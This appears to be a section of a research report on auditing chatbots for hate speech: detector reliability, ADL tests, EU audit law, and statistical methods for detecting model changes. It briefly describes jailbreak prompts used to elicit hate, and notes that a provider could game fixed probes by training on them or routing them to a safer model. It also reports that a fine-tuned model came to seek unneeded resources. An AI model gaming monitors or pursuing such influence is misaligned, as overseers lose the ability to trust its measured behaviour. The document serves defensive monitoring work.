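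Shen and colleagues' analysis suggests that detectors did worse on GPT-4 because its harmless texts contained more swearing. Their conclusion, that detectors lose effectiveness on newer models, is broader. More than half of GPT-4's harmless texts contained swearwords, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's, and the jailbreaks had asked for swearing. For example, GPT-4 praised women's skill at multitasking in obscene terms, and OpenAI's detector flagged this as hate. Perspective correctly classified only 46.3% of GPT-4's harmless texts. At that rate, it would have flagged about 390 of them, more than the 321 texts that were hateful.

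Becker and colleagues extend the conclusion to GPT-5, but their data cannot support this. GPT-5-nano wrote no hateful text, so a detector's F1 on its hateful texts is meaningless.

The two ways of calculating F1 also make similar results look different. TweetHate's overall score appears to fall from 0.864 to 0.844. But the original score is 0.848 when calculated for hateful texts only, using the published precision and recall, so the result hardly changed.

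Thresholds had a larger effect. Becker and colleagues had to reconstruct the original thresholds from the published scores, and then chose their own to maximise F1. With the new thresholds, all but one of the detectors did badly on texts about gay people and flagged harmless sentences, including one whose writer is glad to be gay. With the original thresholds, the problem disappeared. A threshold that works best overall can therefore fail badly for one group. Choosing a threshold on the same texts used to test the detector also makes the detector look better than it would on new texts.

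One of the detectors, Detoxify's "Unbiased" version, may have changed between the two runs. Its recall rose from 0.760 to 0.917 and its precision from 0.691 to 0.727. A lower threshold alone could explain both increases only if about 97% of the newly flagged texts were hateful, compared with 69% of the texts flagged before. An updated model is a more likely explanation.

OpenAI's newer detector, omni-moderation, was clearly ahead on the rerun's new texts, with an F1 of 0.891 against 0.835 for Perspective. On the original texts with human labels, it had scored 0.838, slightly below TweetHate. Becker and colleagues suspect that the detector benefits because the judge is also an OpenAI model. If the two share errors, the detector's mistakes count as correct answers. The new texts might also suit this detector better. Scoring it on the original texts twice, once against the human labels and once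 against the judge's, would separate the two explanations without new data.

### What a cleaner repeat would hold fixed

Both runs support the finding that jailbreaks greatly increase hateful output. In the original, 9% of answers to plain prompts and 45% of answers to jailbroken ones were hateful. In the rerun, which used more models and a different scorer, the figures were 13% and 39%. In both runs, detectors struggled with GPT-4's texts that contained swearing, and TweetHate was the best detector on the original texts. A difference of a few hundred hateful answers between the runs is much weaker evidence, since the counts for the unchanged models differed by up to 432.

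A cleaner repeat would first run the four open models with the original code and settings, and would test other models only once their results matched the old ones to within chance. The same judge would then label both sets of answers, including the refusals, and people would check a sample from every model. Any remaining difference for GPT-4 would be much harder to attribute to the procedure. The repeat would also set detector thresholds on separate texts and use many more than two jailbreaks.

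An exact repeat is no longer possible. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5-nano and the judge, GPT-5-mini, on December 11. Until then, Becker and colleagues could run the same judge on the refusals from the original run, if Shen and colleagues still have them.

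## What periodic audits can and cannot certify

The two HateBench runs were hard to compare partly because the first team did not give the dates of its OpenAI models or publish the code that generated the answers. Periodic audits, in which someone, usually not the developer, examines a model or product at set intervals, are also hard to compare when the auditor omits such details. People also rely on an audit long after the test, so they need to know how long each conclusion holds.

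### Scope and expiry

An audit report needs to state the test date, the model version, whether the auditor used the product or the API, the languages tested, how much access the auditor had to the company's records, the criteria, and who chose the prompts. Each of these limits what the result can show. A low failure rate on English prompts sent through the API is weak evidence about Persian conversations on the chat website. The choice of prompts matters as much as the version, because a company or a critic can shift the failure rate in the direction they want by picking prompts that the model handles well or badly.

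Some conclusions stay true whatever the company does next, while others need new evidence after the next update.

| Conclusion | When it lapses |
|---|---|
| The chatbot gave this hateful answer on this date | Never |
| The company released an update without testing it for hate speech | Never |
| This downloaded model fails on 2% of the test prompts | When someone fine-tunes it or changes its settings |
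| This product fails on 2% of the test prompts | At the next change to its model, system prompt, router, filters or tools |
| Product A fails less often than product B | At the next such change to either product |
| The company tests every update and acts on the results | When its staff or procedures change |

A product's failure rate may well be the same after an update, but the auditor no longer has evidence that it is. The rate can also change a lot, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they retested ChatGPT-5.

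Only the conclusion in the last row covers versions released after the audit. It covers them indirectly, because a company that normally tests its complete chatbot can still release a faulty update, as xAI did with Grok.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot every *T* months, and a fault appears at a random time and persists until an audit finds it. On average, the next audit comes *T*/2 after the fault appears. If each audit finds the fault with probability *d*, independently of the others, it takes 1/*d* audits on average to find it. Each audit after the first adds another *T*, so

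mean delay = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

| Interval | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| Three months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.5 months |
| One month | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 4.5 months |

A yearly audit that detects a fault half the time takes an average of 18 months to find it, compared with six months for a perfect yearly audit. Holding the imperfect audit every four months would also reduce the average delay to six months.

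The chance *d* that an audit finds a fault depends on how many of its prompts can trigger that fault. If a model fails on 1% of requests of a certain kind, 69 independent prompts of that kind find the fault half the time. Finding it 95% of the time takes 299 prompts, and the mean delay before a yearly audit of that size finds the fault is about 6.6 months. An audit with thousands of prompts can still have a low *d* for a particular fault if only a few of them concern the affected group or language.

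The formula is too optimistic when the auditor reuses the same prompts. Suppose a fixed set always reveals the same half of all faults and no others. Averaged over all faults, *d* is 0.5, but a yearly audit finds that half after six months on average and never finds the rest. Each audit needs some new prompts to have a chance of finding the remaining faults.

A quarterly or yearly snapshot is unlikely to catch a fault that lasts only hours. Grok's antisemitic posts continued for about 16 hours, and a quarter has about 2,190 hours. If an auditor runs the whole test at one moment each quarter, the chance of testing during a given 16-hour fault is 16/2,190, or 0.7%. For a yearly snapshot, it is less than 0.2%.

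Spreading the test over a longer period makes it more likely to overlap with a fault. If the fault lasts *L* hours, the test lasts *D* hours, and tests start every *T* hours, the chance of overlap is (*L* + *D*)/*T*. For a 16-hour fault and three weeks of testing each quarter, that is (16 + 504)/2,190, or 24%. But if the chatbot answers 200 prompts spread evenly over those three weeks, it will answer only about six during the fault.

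### The Anti-Defamation League's tests

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, has tested chatbots several times. In March 2026, shortly after a war between the United States and Iran began, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight questions in English and Persian, ten times each. The ADL's *Lost in Translation* reports that all four were less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question asked whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini always pointed out in English that the term was antisemitic, but in Persian, where the word is a common insult, it mostly discussed national interests and strategy.

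The ADL counts 800 answers, but the method it describes (eight questions, each asked ten times, to four chatbots in two languages) would produce only 640. Repeating the questions shows how much the answers vary, but the ADL asked each chatbot only eight different questions per language. It lists ChatGPT's model as "GPT-5", a name that could by then refer to several releases.

The researchers wrote the questions for an imagined user who had come across conspiracy theories, and deliberately added derogatory terms well known in Iran. This is a sensible way to look for a weakness, but it cannot show how often Persian speakers run into one. The researchers translated the Persian answers with Gemini 3.1 Pro, used GPT-4.1 to draft a summary of the main points, and read the answers themselves. A native speaker reviewed a random sample of 20 translations. Even if all 20 were accurate, up to 14% of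 the others could contain errors, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

The ADL did not publish a score for each answer and describes the results in phrases such as "nearly every" and "rarely", so readers cannot calculate a failure rate or tell whether a repeat next year shows an improvement. The criteria are also open to dispute. Asked whether President Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said in one Persian answer that the phrase often had antisemitic undertones in some circles, but also stressed the Israeli government's influence on him. A scorer who looked for any mention of antisemitism would pass this answer and one who required a firm rejection would fail it, but neither would be measuring whether the answer is itself hate speech.

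Part of the gap between the English and Persian answers was in factual information. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English answers and none in Persian, and several chatbots' Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical. Because the war had only just begun, a likely explanation is that the chatbots searched the web less often for Persian questions. If so, part of the fix would be to change the search tool. Because the ADL tested the chatbots from outside, it could only note that the cause was unclear.

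The report is more cautious than the publicity for it. The researchers acknowledge that they applied a "Western framework" and write that many Persian answers reflect ordinary Persian usage more than failure by the chatbots. The ADL's press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), makes a stronger claim in its title, and an ADL director called the gaps "systemic failures" in The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian*. The ADL is a campaign group with reasons to emphasise failures, but it published its questions, so others can repeat the test. The result is good evidence that these products treated these questions differently in English and Persian in March 2026, and a good reason not to rely on audits in English alone.

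The press release came out on July 8, 100 days after the last test. By then, OpenAI had introduced at least one newer model for ChatGPT, GPT-5.5 Instant. With the same lag, even a perfect yearly audit would make a fault public more than nine months after it appeared, on average.

The ADL's largest test is its AI Index, which it described in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Between August and October 2025, researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models on 37 topics. Human and AI evaluators assessed the chats, which took five forms, including survey questions, longer conversations and requests to summarise documents. Claude came first with 80 points out of 100. The models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, so an audit that used only survey questions would have made all six look better.

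If the chats were spread evenly, each model had about 113 chats per topic and 23 for each combination of topic and form. The overall scores are therefore much more precise than the scores for individual topics or combinations. The ADL says its results "capture a moment in time" and could differ today. It also designed the test to reflect average users, so a high score does not show how a model would respond to people who try to provoke it.

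An earlier ADL test ranked the models differently. In March 2025, Gemini did best, Llama showed the most pronounced bias, and ChatGPT and Claude showed significant anti-Israel bias, according to a news report on the website Madan. Claude's later first place could reflect better models, different questions or different scoring, and the two rankings alone are not enough to tell which. The OECD's *ADL Uncovers Anti-Jewish and Anti-Israel Bias in Major AI Models* (2025), an entry in a public database, still records the earlier findings as an "AI incident".

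For a study of 17 open-source models, the ADL used much more elaborate prompts. One began with a grandmother who had fallen down the stairs, and others involved invented 18th-century German authors. The Forward's *ADL says bots can be tricked into antisemitism* questions whether models that need such prompts are "easily" manipulated, as the ADL said. The prompts fairly test what a determined person can get from a model, but they reveal little about what ordinary users will see. The results should stay valid longer than those for commercial chatbots, since anyone who keeps a copy of the same model can reproduce them.

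Other groups start from hateful content that has already spread. CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* collected 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from social media, which together had more than 30 million views. This collection shows what reaches the public, which the ADL's tests do not. But it can't be used to calculate any model's failure rate, because nobody knows how many requests the models refused or answered harmlessly.

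### What EU law requires

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

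The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires each of these audits to cover the whole period since the previous one. If the company broke a rule for only part of that time, the auditor must record it. Samples must represent the whole period and take account of changes to the service. The company must give the auditor access to the necessary data, staff, computer systems and test environments.

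An auditor with such access could find a 16-hour fault months later if the company has kept the conversations, but the chance of finding it depends heavily on how the auditor samples them. Suppose traffic is steady and 5% of the answers during the fault are hateful. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from the whole year would include about two from those 16 hours, and would have only a 9% chance of including a hateful answer from the fault. If the auditor instead drew 200 conversations from the first hours after each recorded update, and one of those updates had caused the fault, the auditor would almost certainly find a hateful answer.

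A positive opinion means that the auditor has "high but not absolute" confidence that the company met its legal duties, such as identifying risks and taking reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. It does not certify a low rate of hate speech. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses to monitor compliance. If they find that the company complies by those benchmarks but have remarks on the benchmarks, the conclusion is "positive with comments". A company with a saturated hate speech test could therefore pass, with a comment that it needs a harder one. Auditors can run their own tests, including adversarial ones, and must do so when they have reasonable doubts about compliance.

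The rules also require the auditor to check whether the company considered how its risks vary by region and language, and to compare risks before and after it introduced its safety measures. An auditor who took these provisions seriously would ask for results in several languages and from several dates, which a single test in English cannot provide.

*EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under this regime. The designation, dated August 31, 2026, classes it as a very large search engine. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply. Under the audit rules, the first audited period starts then and the report is due within a year, so it may not be ready until around January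 2028.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may not cover every conversation with ChatGPT. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base there, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. An auditor who examined only answers that use web search would miss hateful jokes and stories that the model writes without searching. The designation also lets vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study such risks.

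Besides the audits, Article 34 of the DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires companies to assess their own risks every year, and also before they introduce functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. That might cover a new voice mode or image generator, but probably not an edit to a system prompt, which can matter just as much.

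The EU's AI Act has separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models and document adversarial testing. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for evaluation in particular before a model first goes on the market, followed by continuous risk assessment and monitoring. It is less clear whether hate speech counts as a systemic risk, because the Act defines such risks as specific to "high-impact capabilities" and a developer could argue that much weaker models write hate speech too.

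*Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan* covers AI systems in uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. It requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can check its "continuous compliance". The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, according to an annotated version of *Article 72*. An ordinary chatbot would not fall under this rule just because it can produce hateful text.

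| Duty | Who carries it out | When | Snapshot or continuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | Independent auditor | At least yearly | Looks back over the whole period |
| DSA risk assessment | The company | Yearly and before critical new functions | Repeated snapshots |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The developer | Before release and afterwards | Snapshot, then continuing assessment |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Throughout the system's life | Continuing monitoring |

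None of these rules sets a maximum rate of hateful answers or the number of prompts to test. A DSA auditor must state a materiality threshold, which is how large a shortfall must be before it affects the conclusion, but may express it in words instead of a number. Two companies could therefore both receive positive opinions while their chatbots produce hate speech at very different rates.

### What an auditor can see

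Automated monitoring can show that hateful answers became more common on a given day. Finding out why requires the update records, the system prompts from before and after, internal test results and the people who approved the release. After an incident like Grok's, an auditor working under the DSA could ask for the old system prompts and a test environment to try them in. An auditor with similar access to ChatGPT could check whether it had searched the web to answer the ADL's Persian questions.

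Auditors can also find problems that a model's answers don't reveal. For example, a company may have seen a bad test result before release and ignored it, or it may have nobody on staff who can read the language in which complaints arrive. An auditor who interviews employees and reads their documents may discover this, but a program that sends prompts cannot.

Under the DSA, one negative conclusion on any legal duty makes the auditor's overall opinion on those duties negative, and the company must respond in writing. A monitoring chart has no such effect unless someone has a duty to act on it. Auditors can press the company to act by checking whether it investigated its alarms and how quickly it fixed the faults.

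Independence is harder to secure. DSA auditors are chosen and paid by the company they examine. The ban on result-based fees removes the most obvious incentive to favor the company, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year. The ADL doesn't rely on the companies for work, but it has a cause to promote and no access to their internal records. The two kinds of audit can correct each other to some extent. If a campaign group reports a gap between two languages, the official auditor can look for it in the company's own data.

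An auditor could also use this access to examine the company's monitoring system. That would include checking a sample of the scorer's labels, confirming that the logs are complete, and planting known hateful answers to see whether they raise an alarm. This approach fits the DSA's audit rules, which already require auditors to test internal controls. Its findings also remain valid after the next model update, as long as the company keeps the same system running and the scorer still works on the new model's answers.

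### Audits triggered by updates

Testing after every update is a middle course between a yearly audit and continuous evaluation. If faults arise only through updates and each update triggers a test, the first test takes place as soon as the fault appears. With an interval of *U* between updates, the mean delay is

*U*(1/*d* − 1)

Suppose an auditor can run 12,000 relevant prompts a year, and an update makes the model fail on one in 1,000 of them. A yearly audit with all 12,000 prompts is almost certain to find the fault, but with a mean delay of six months. If the company updates the model monthly and the auditor runs 1,000 different prompts after each update, each audit's chance of finding the fault, *d*, is only 63%, but the mean delay falls to about 18 days. If the monthly audits were on dates unrelated to the updates, the mean delay would be about a month, so most of the gain comes from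 testing more often.

The calculation leaves out the fixed cost of an audit. Interviews and document reviews would be far too expensive to repeat every month, and a company may change a system prompt or filter much more often than that. A practical approach would be to run a short automated test after every change and a full audit only after a major release or a bad result.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, follows a similar plan for models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they define and justify, for example by time, stage of development or level of user access. They also monitor the model after release and take serious incidents into account. A full risk assessment takes place at least before release and again under conditions set out in the code.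 Developers do most of this work themselves, so the scheme lacks the independence of a DSA audit. The Commission notes in its DSA audit rules that more than one audit a year may be necessary in some cases, but the rules do not tie these audits to updates.

An update can trigger an outside audit only if the auditors know about it. A company could give them a log of every change to the model, system prompt, router and filters, with the time and a short description of each. Without a log, an auditor has to infer changes from the system's answers. The company also needs a clear rule for what counts as an update, or staff may release an edit that looks small without triggering an audit.

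Some faults appear without any update, for instance when a chatbot's web search finds new hateful material or a new slur gets past an unchanged filter. Tests triggered only by updates would miss such faults until the next release, so auditors also need to test on fixed dates.

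## Repeated probing and the detection of change

In scheduled probing, one form of continuous evaluation, a tester sends the same prompts to the live product every day or week, compares the answers with a baseline, and flags differences larger than chance would explain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for such monitoring in research on chatbots and politics because it can reveal trends and undisclosed changes that one-off audits miss. The Endowment also warns that monitoring becomes costly and complex once it covers many topics, models and countries.

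Frequent probing helps most with short faults. A quick test at a random time each day would have had about a 67% chance of falling within the 16 hours when Grok was posting antisemitic content, compared with 0.7% for a quarterly snapshot. If a tester had instead spread 500 prompts evenly over the day, about 333 would have reached Grok during the fault.

### The procedure

1. **Send the prompts to the live product.** Each prompt starts a new chat with the same settings. The tester records the time and any model name the product displays. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that ChatGPT's app mostly served a weaker model than the one it had tested through the API, and sometimes a stronger one.
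2. **Build a baseline.** The tester collects several answers to each prompt over several days, so that the baseline includes ordinary variation.
3. **Repeat on a schedule.** Every run uses the same prompts and the same number of answers per prompt.
4. **Score the answers.** A pinned scorer labels them and also rescores a control set, which shows whether the scorer itself has changed.
5. **Calculate a test statistic.** This is usually the difference between the two failure rates, divided by its standard error.
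6. **Check each alarm.** The tester repeats the run, and people read the answers behind the alarm. If the change is real, the new answers become a second baseline. The tester keeps the original as well, because a series of small rises could each escape notice.

The human check also makes real changes easier to detect. Suppose a scorer catches 80% of hateful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true failure rate rises from 1% to 3%, the measured rate rises from 5.75% to 7.25%. With 500 answers per run, that increase is less than one standard error. If people then read every flagged answer, about 29 from the baseline and 36 from the new run, without knowing which run it came from, and discard the false alarms, the rates become 0.8% and 2.4%. The difference is then about two standard errors.

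### How many answers a change requires

With a perfect scorer and 500 independent answers per run, the same rise from 1% to 3% means about 5 failures in the baseline and 15 in the new run. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.01 × 0.99/500 + 0.03 × 0.97/500) ≈ 0.0088

The rise of 0.02 is therefore about 2.3 standard errors, just above the 1.96 needed at the usual 5% level. A change of this size would still trigger the alarm only about 60% of the time, because the number of failures varies from run to run. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂, each run needs

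*n* ≈ 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Rise in the failure rate | Answers needed per run | Time to collect them at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 1 day |
| 1% to 3% | 770 | 2 days |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 5 days |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 16 days |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 86 days |

Daily probing can find a large fault quickly, but it takes months to find a small one. If a service receives millions of hateful requests, a rise from 1% to 1.2% in the share that get hateful answers could still mean thousands more such answers.

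Collecting a larger baseline improves the test and takes little extra work, because the tester does it only once. If 10,000 or more baseline answers establish that the normal failure rate is close to 1%, the tester can raise an alarm whenever a daily run of 500 answers produces at least ten failures. The alarm would go off on about 3% of days if the product had not changed, and on about 93% of days if its failure rate had risen to 3%.

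### The drift statistic

A failure rate can stay the same while a model's answers to individual prompts change. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed systems, define a drift statistic that captures such changes:

*D* = share of prompts *x* for which *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* of the system gives for prompt *x*, such as answering, declining or referring the request to a person. If 10 of 500 prompts newly fail and 10 others newly pass, *D* is 4% even though the failure rate is unchanged.

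Abbas and colleagues point out that the statistic does not detect a change in what an answer says if the outcome type stays the same. For example, if the old version gave a harmless answer to a request for a joke about a group and the new version gives a hateful one, both versions have "answered" and *D* records no change. Someone testing for hate speech should therefore use outcomes such as "refusal", "harmless answer" and "hateful answer". Even then, *D* does not show whether the changes were for better or worse, or whether a hateful answer became more severe.

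An unchanged model can also have a *D* above zero, because its answers vary. If a prompt fails 20% of the time, two tries will have different outcomes 32% of the time. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023 in which repeated runs of the same version differed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. A *D* of 5% could therefore be a real change or noise, and to tell which, the tester needs to know how often repeated runs of the old version differ.

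Counting how many prompts changed in each direction gives a sharper test. Suppose failures rise from 5 to 15 out of 500. If the original five prompts still fail, ten prompts have gone from passing to failing and none the other way. Given ten changes, an unchanged model would produce such a one-sided result only 0.2% of the time. If the original five now pass and 15 others fail, an unchanged model would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The evidence of change is much stronger in the first case, even though the failure rates are the same in both.

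### Daily tests and false alarms

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm on one run in twenty when nothing has changed. Daily tests therefore give about 18 false alarms a year, half of them apparent improvements. The alarms may also come in clusters, because if the baseline happens to contain unusually few failures, every later run will look worse.

The tester could set a stricter threshold, but that would make real faults harder to find. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each of the 365 tests would need a significance level of about 0.014%, which requires a difference of 3.8 standard errors. A rise from 1% to 3% in a run of 500 would then trigger an alarm only about 6% of the time.

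Sequential tests avoid much of this loss by accumulating evidence from one run to the next. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a method called testing by betting. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model has changed. For each prompt, the tester scores one answer from the baseline version, *b*, and one from the current version, *b*′. The gambler's wealth *W* then becomes

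*W*ₜ = *W*ₜ₋₁ × (1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′))

The function φ determines the bet, and the tester must choose it before seeing the new scores. In a simple version, *W* is multiplied by 1.5 when only the current answer is hateful, by 0.5 when only the baseline answer is hateful, and otherwise stays the same. If the model has not changed, the first two cases are equally likely, so the average factor is 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that *W* ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check *W* after every prompt and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole test.

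With this simple bet, eight prompts on which only the current answer is hateful are enough to raise an alarm, provided there are none on which only the earlier answer is hateful, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. If the failure rate has risen from 1% to 3%, the alarm takes roughly 600 prompts on average, or a little over a day of probing.

Richter and colleagues use a small neural network to learn the bet from earlier answers. They tested the method on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the answers with Perspective. For each of three open models, they made ten versions with weakened safety training. Within 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared a model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

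They also let the tester ignore small differences by dividing each factor by exp(ε), where ε is the tolerated distance between the two sets of scores. One natural choice for ε is the distance that a change in sampling settings produces. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions of Llama 3 that they had trained on unrelated tasks. One of those versions was more toxic than a model trained to refuse less.

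This method needs new baseline answers for each day's test. If the tester reuses the same stored answers, any chance quirk in them is counted as new evidence every day, and the 5% guarantee no longer holds. At 500 prompts a day, a year of testing requires 182,500 baseline answers. Richter and colleagues suggest that a regulator, for example, could use the method to compare a deployed model with the version it certified. The regulator would need continued access to the certified version or a very large store of its answers.

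The test can also become slow to detect a change after a long period without one. Bets tend to lose money while the model is unchanged, so when a fault does appear, winning bets must first make up those losses. The tester can restart the test every week, but this allows up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average, which is still far fewer than 18.

### An instrument checked against known changes

These calculations assume the tester knows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan's fine-tuning study, from October 2026, measured this variation directly. Every version of the two models answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should have differed only by chance. On questions about self-interest, the typical difference was about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

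Kaplan created changes of known strength by varying the share of the harmful medical advice in the 6,000 training examples from none to all. Kaplan also compared the results with those of a model trained only on correct advice, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of further training. This comparison mattered because training on correct advice alone made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests.

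In a preliminary run, Kaplan asked 47 questions covering seven dimensions of behaviour, each in six wordings. After the model was trained on entirely harmful advice, its overall score showed no clear change (−2.6 points, 95% interval −8.2 to +2.4). But its score for self-interest, which measures whether a model declines resources or influence it doesn't need, fell by about 18 points. With newly written questions, the fall was 12 points (interval 8 to 17). The overall score hid this real change because most dimensions barely moved.

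The same thing could easily happen with hate speech. In a set of 500 prompts, with 20 about each of 25 groups, an update might raise the failure rate for one group from 1% to 30% and leave the others at 1%. The overall rate would rise to only 2.2%, an increase of about 1.5 standard errors, so the usual test would probably miss it. An alarm for any group with at least three failures would catch the fault on 96% of days. It would also raise about nine false alarms a year, each of which people could check by reading a handful of answers.

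Other parts of Kaplan's study are harder to apply to hateful output. The study had no separate test of hate speech and did not examine updates by commercial providers. Its closest test used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. The smallest change this test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, far larger than most changes a tester of hate speech would want to find. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change of 1 point would take about 4,200 to 18,500 questions.

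Current models also rarely fail on ordinary hateful requests, which leaves little room for a score to improve. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model's initial score is not near either end of the scale. For hate speech, that means requests hard enough that the model fails some of them. Researchers could introduce changes of known strength here too, for example by training an open model on data with a rising share of hateful answers. This would show which changes the prompts and the scorer can detect, although a commercial model might change differently.

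Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and only 2–16% from the scorer, so extra questions would improve precision more than a better scorer would. Kaplan also argues that a scorer's errors cancel if they are the same before and after the change. That assumption is less safe for hate speech. If an updated model starts to use a slur that the scorer misses, the error appears only after the update and hides the change.

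Readings of the same unmodified model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points. Someone testing a commercial product cannot choose the server, which is another reason to collect the baseline over several days.

### Cheap alarms for silent updates

Running a full set of hateful prompts is an expensive way to find out whether a provider has changed a model at all. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that a researcher tried to monitor five models with a general benchmark in *DailyBench*, but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Their own, much cheaper method uses only the first word or word fragment of each answer.

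At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely next token. For some prompts, two tokens are almost tied, and a tiny change to the model can make it consistently choose one of them. To find such prompts, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They sample each remaining prompt 50 times as a reference. Later, they send five of these prompts three times each and check whether the mix of answers has changed.

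Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models that they had changed slightly. Its ROC-AUC, here the chance that it ranks a changed model above an unchanged one, was 0.9. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the best rival that also needed only the model's output, which scored 0.88.

They then checked 53 commercial endpoints (addresses at which providers serve models) once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirms one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven are less certain, and the study covered only inexpensive endpoints, so the proportion may not apply to leading models.

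An alarm of this kind shows that something has changed but not whether the model has become more hateful, so it works best as a trigger for running the full set of hateful prompts. The tester must also be able to set the temperature and see the first token, which may not be possible in a chat window or when the chain of thought is hidden. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares features of ordinary answers, such as word count and the share of long words. A tester could use this comparison on a chat product, but a model can become more hateful without changing the length of its answers.

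At $1.20 per million output tokens, the average price in Chauvin and colleagues' study, collecting 500 answers a day, each 300 tokens long, would cost about $66 a year before scoring. Collecting 43,000 a day would cost about $5,700 a year, and doing so for five products in ten languages would cost about $280,000. Leading models cost more per token. Most testers will therefore have to choose between detecting small changes and covering many groups and languages.

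### Public trackers

A few organisations publish repeated results, but their coverage of hate speech is limited. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on December 1 that combines five tests and balances refusals of harmful requests against answers to harmless ones. The index's first version concentrates on harms that are almost universally condemned, including self-harm, child abuse and weapons. Artificial Analysis left bias and marginalisation for later because the correct response is a matter of judgement. It runs open models without safety filters, so those results do not describe a finished product.

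Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists harmful content and bias among its nine risk areas and has published reports on 78 models. The company tests each new release and keeps its prompts private. It gets new attacks from public competitions. In the November 2026 round, more than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards. A tracker that tests new releases can still miss changes a provider makes to a model between releases.

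SpeechMap tracks how models respond to requests for contentious speech, a wider category than hate speech. A higher score means that a model writes more of what it is asked to, so the project is most useful for detecting excessive refusal. It has run into two problems of long-running trackers. First, it had to replace its judge model and analyse how the change affected its results. Second, after SpeechMap reported scores of 98.1% for Mistral 3 Large and 98% for Grok 4, its author asked whether the test was saturating. The author answered that the project exists to follow trends, but scores so close to the ceiling can reveal only a change towards more refusal.

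The ADL's AI Index is closer to the subject, but its results come from a single period in 2025. None of these projects provides a daily record of hateful output from live chatbots.

### Stable and fresh prompts

A fixed set of probes becomes less informative over time, like any other fixed benchmark, and its results can then stay flat while harmful output increases. Repeated testing can speed up this decline, because the provider receives the same prompts every day and could train on them or send them to a safer model.

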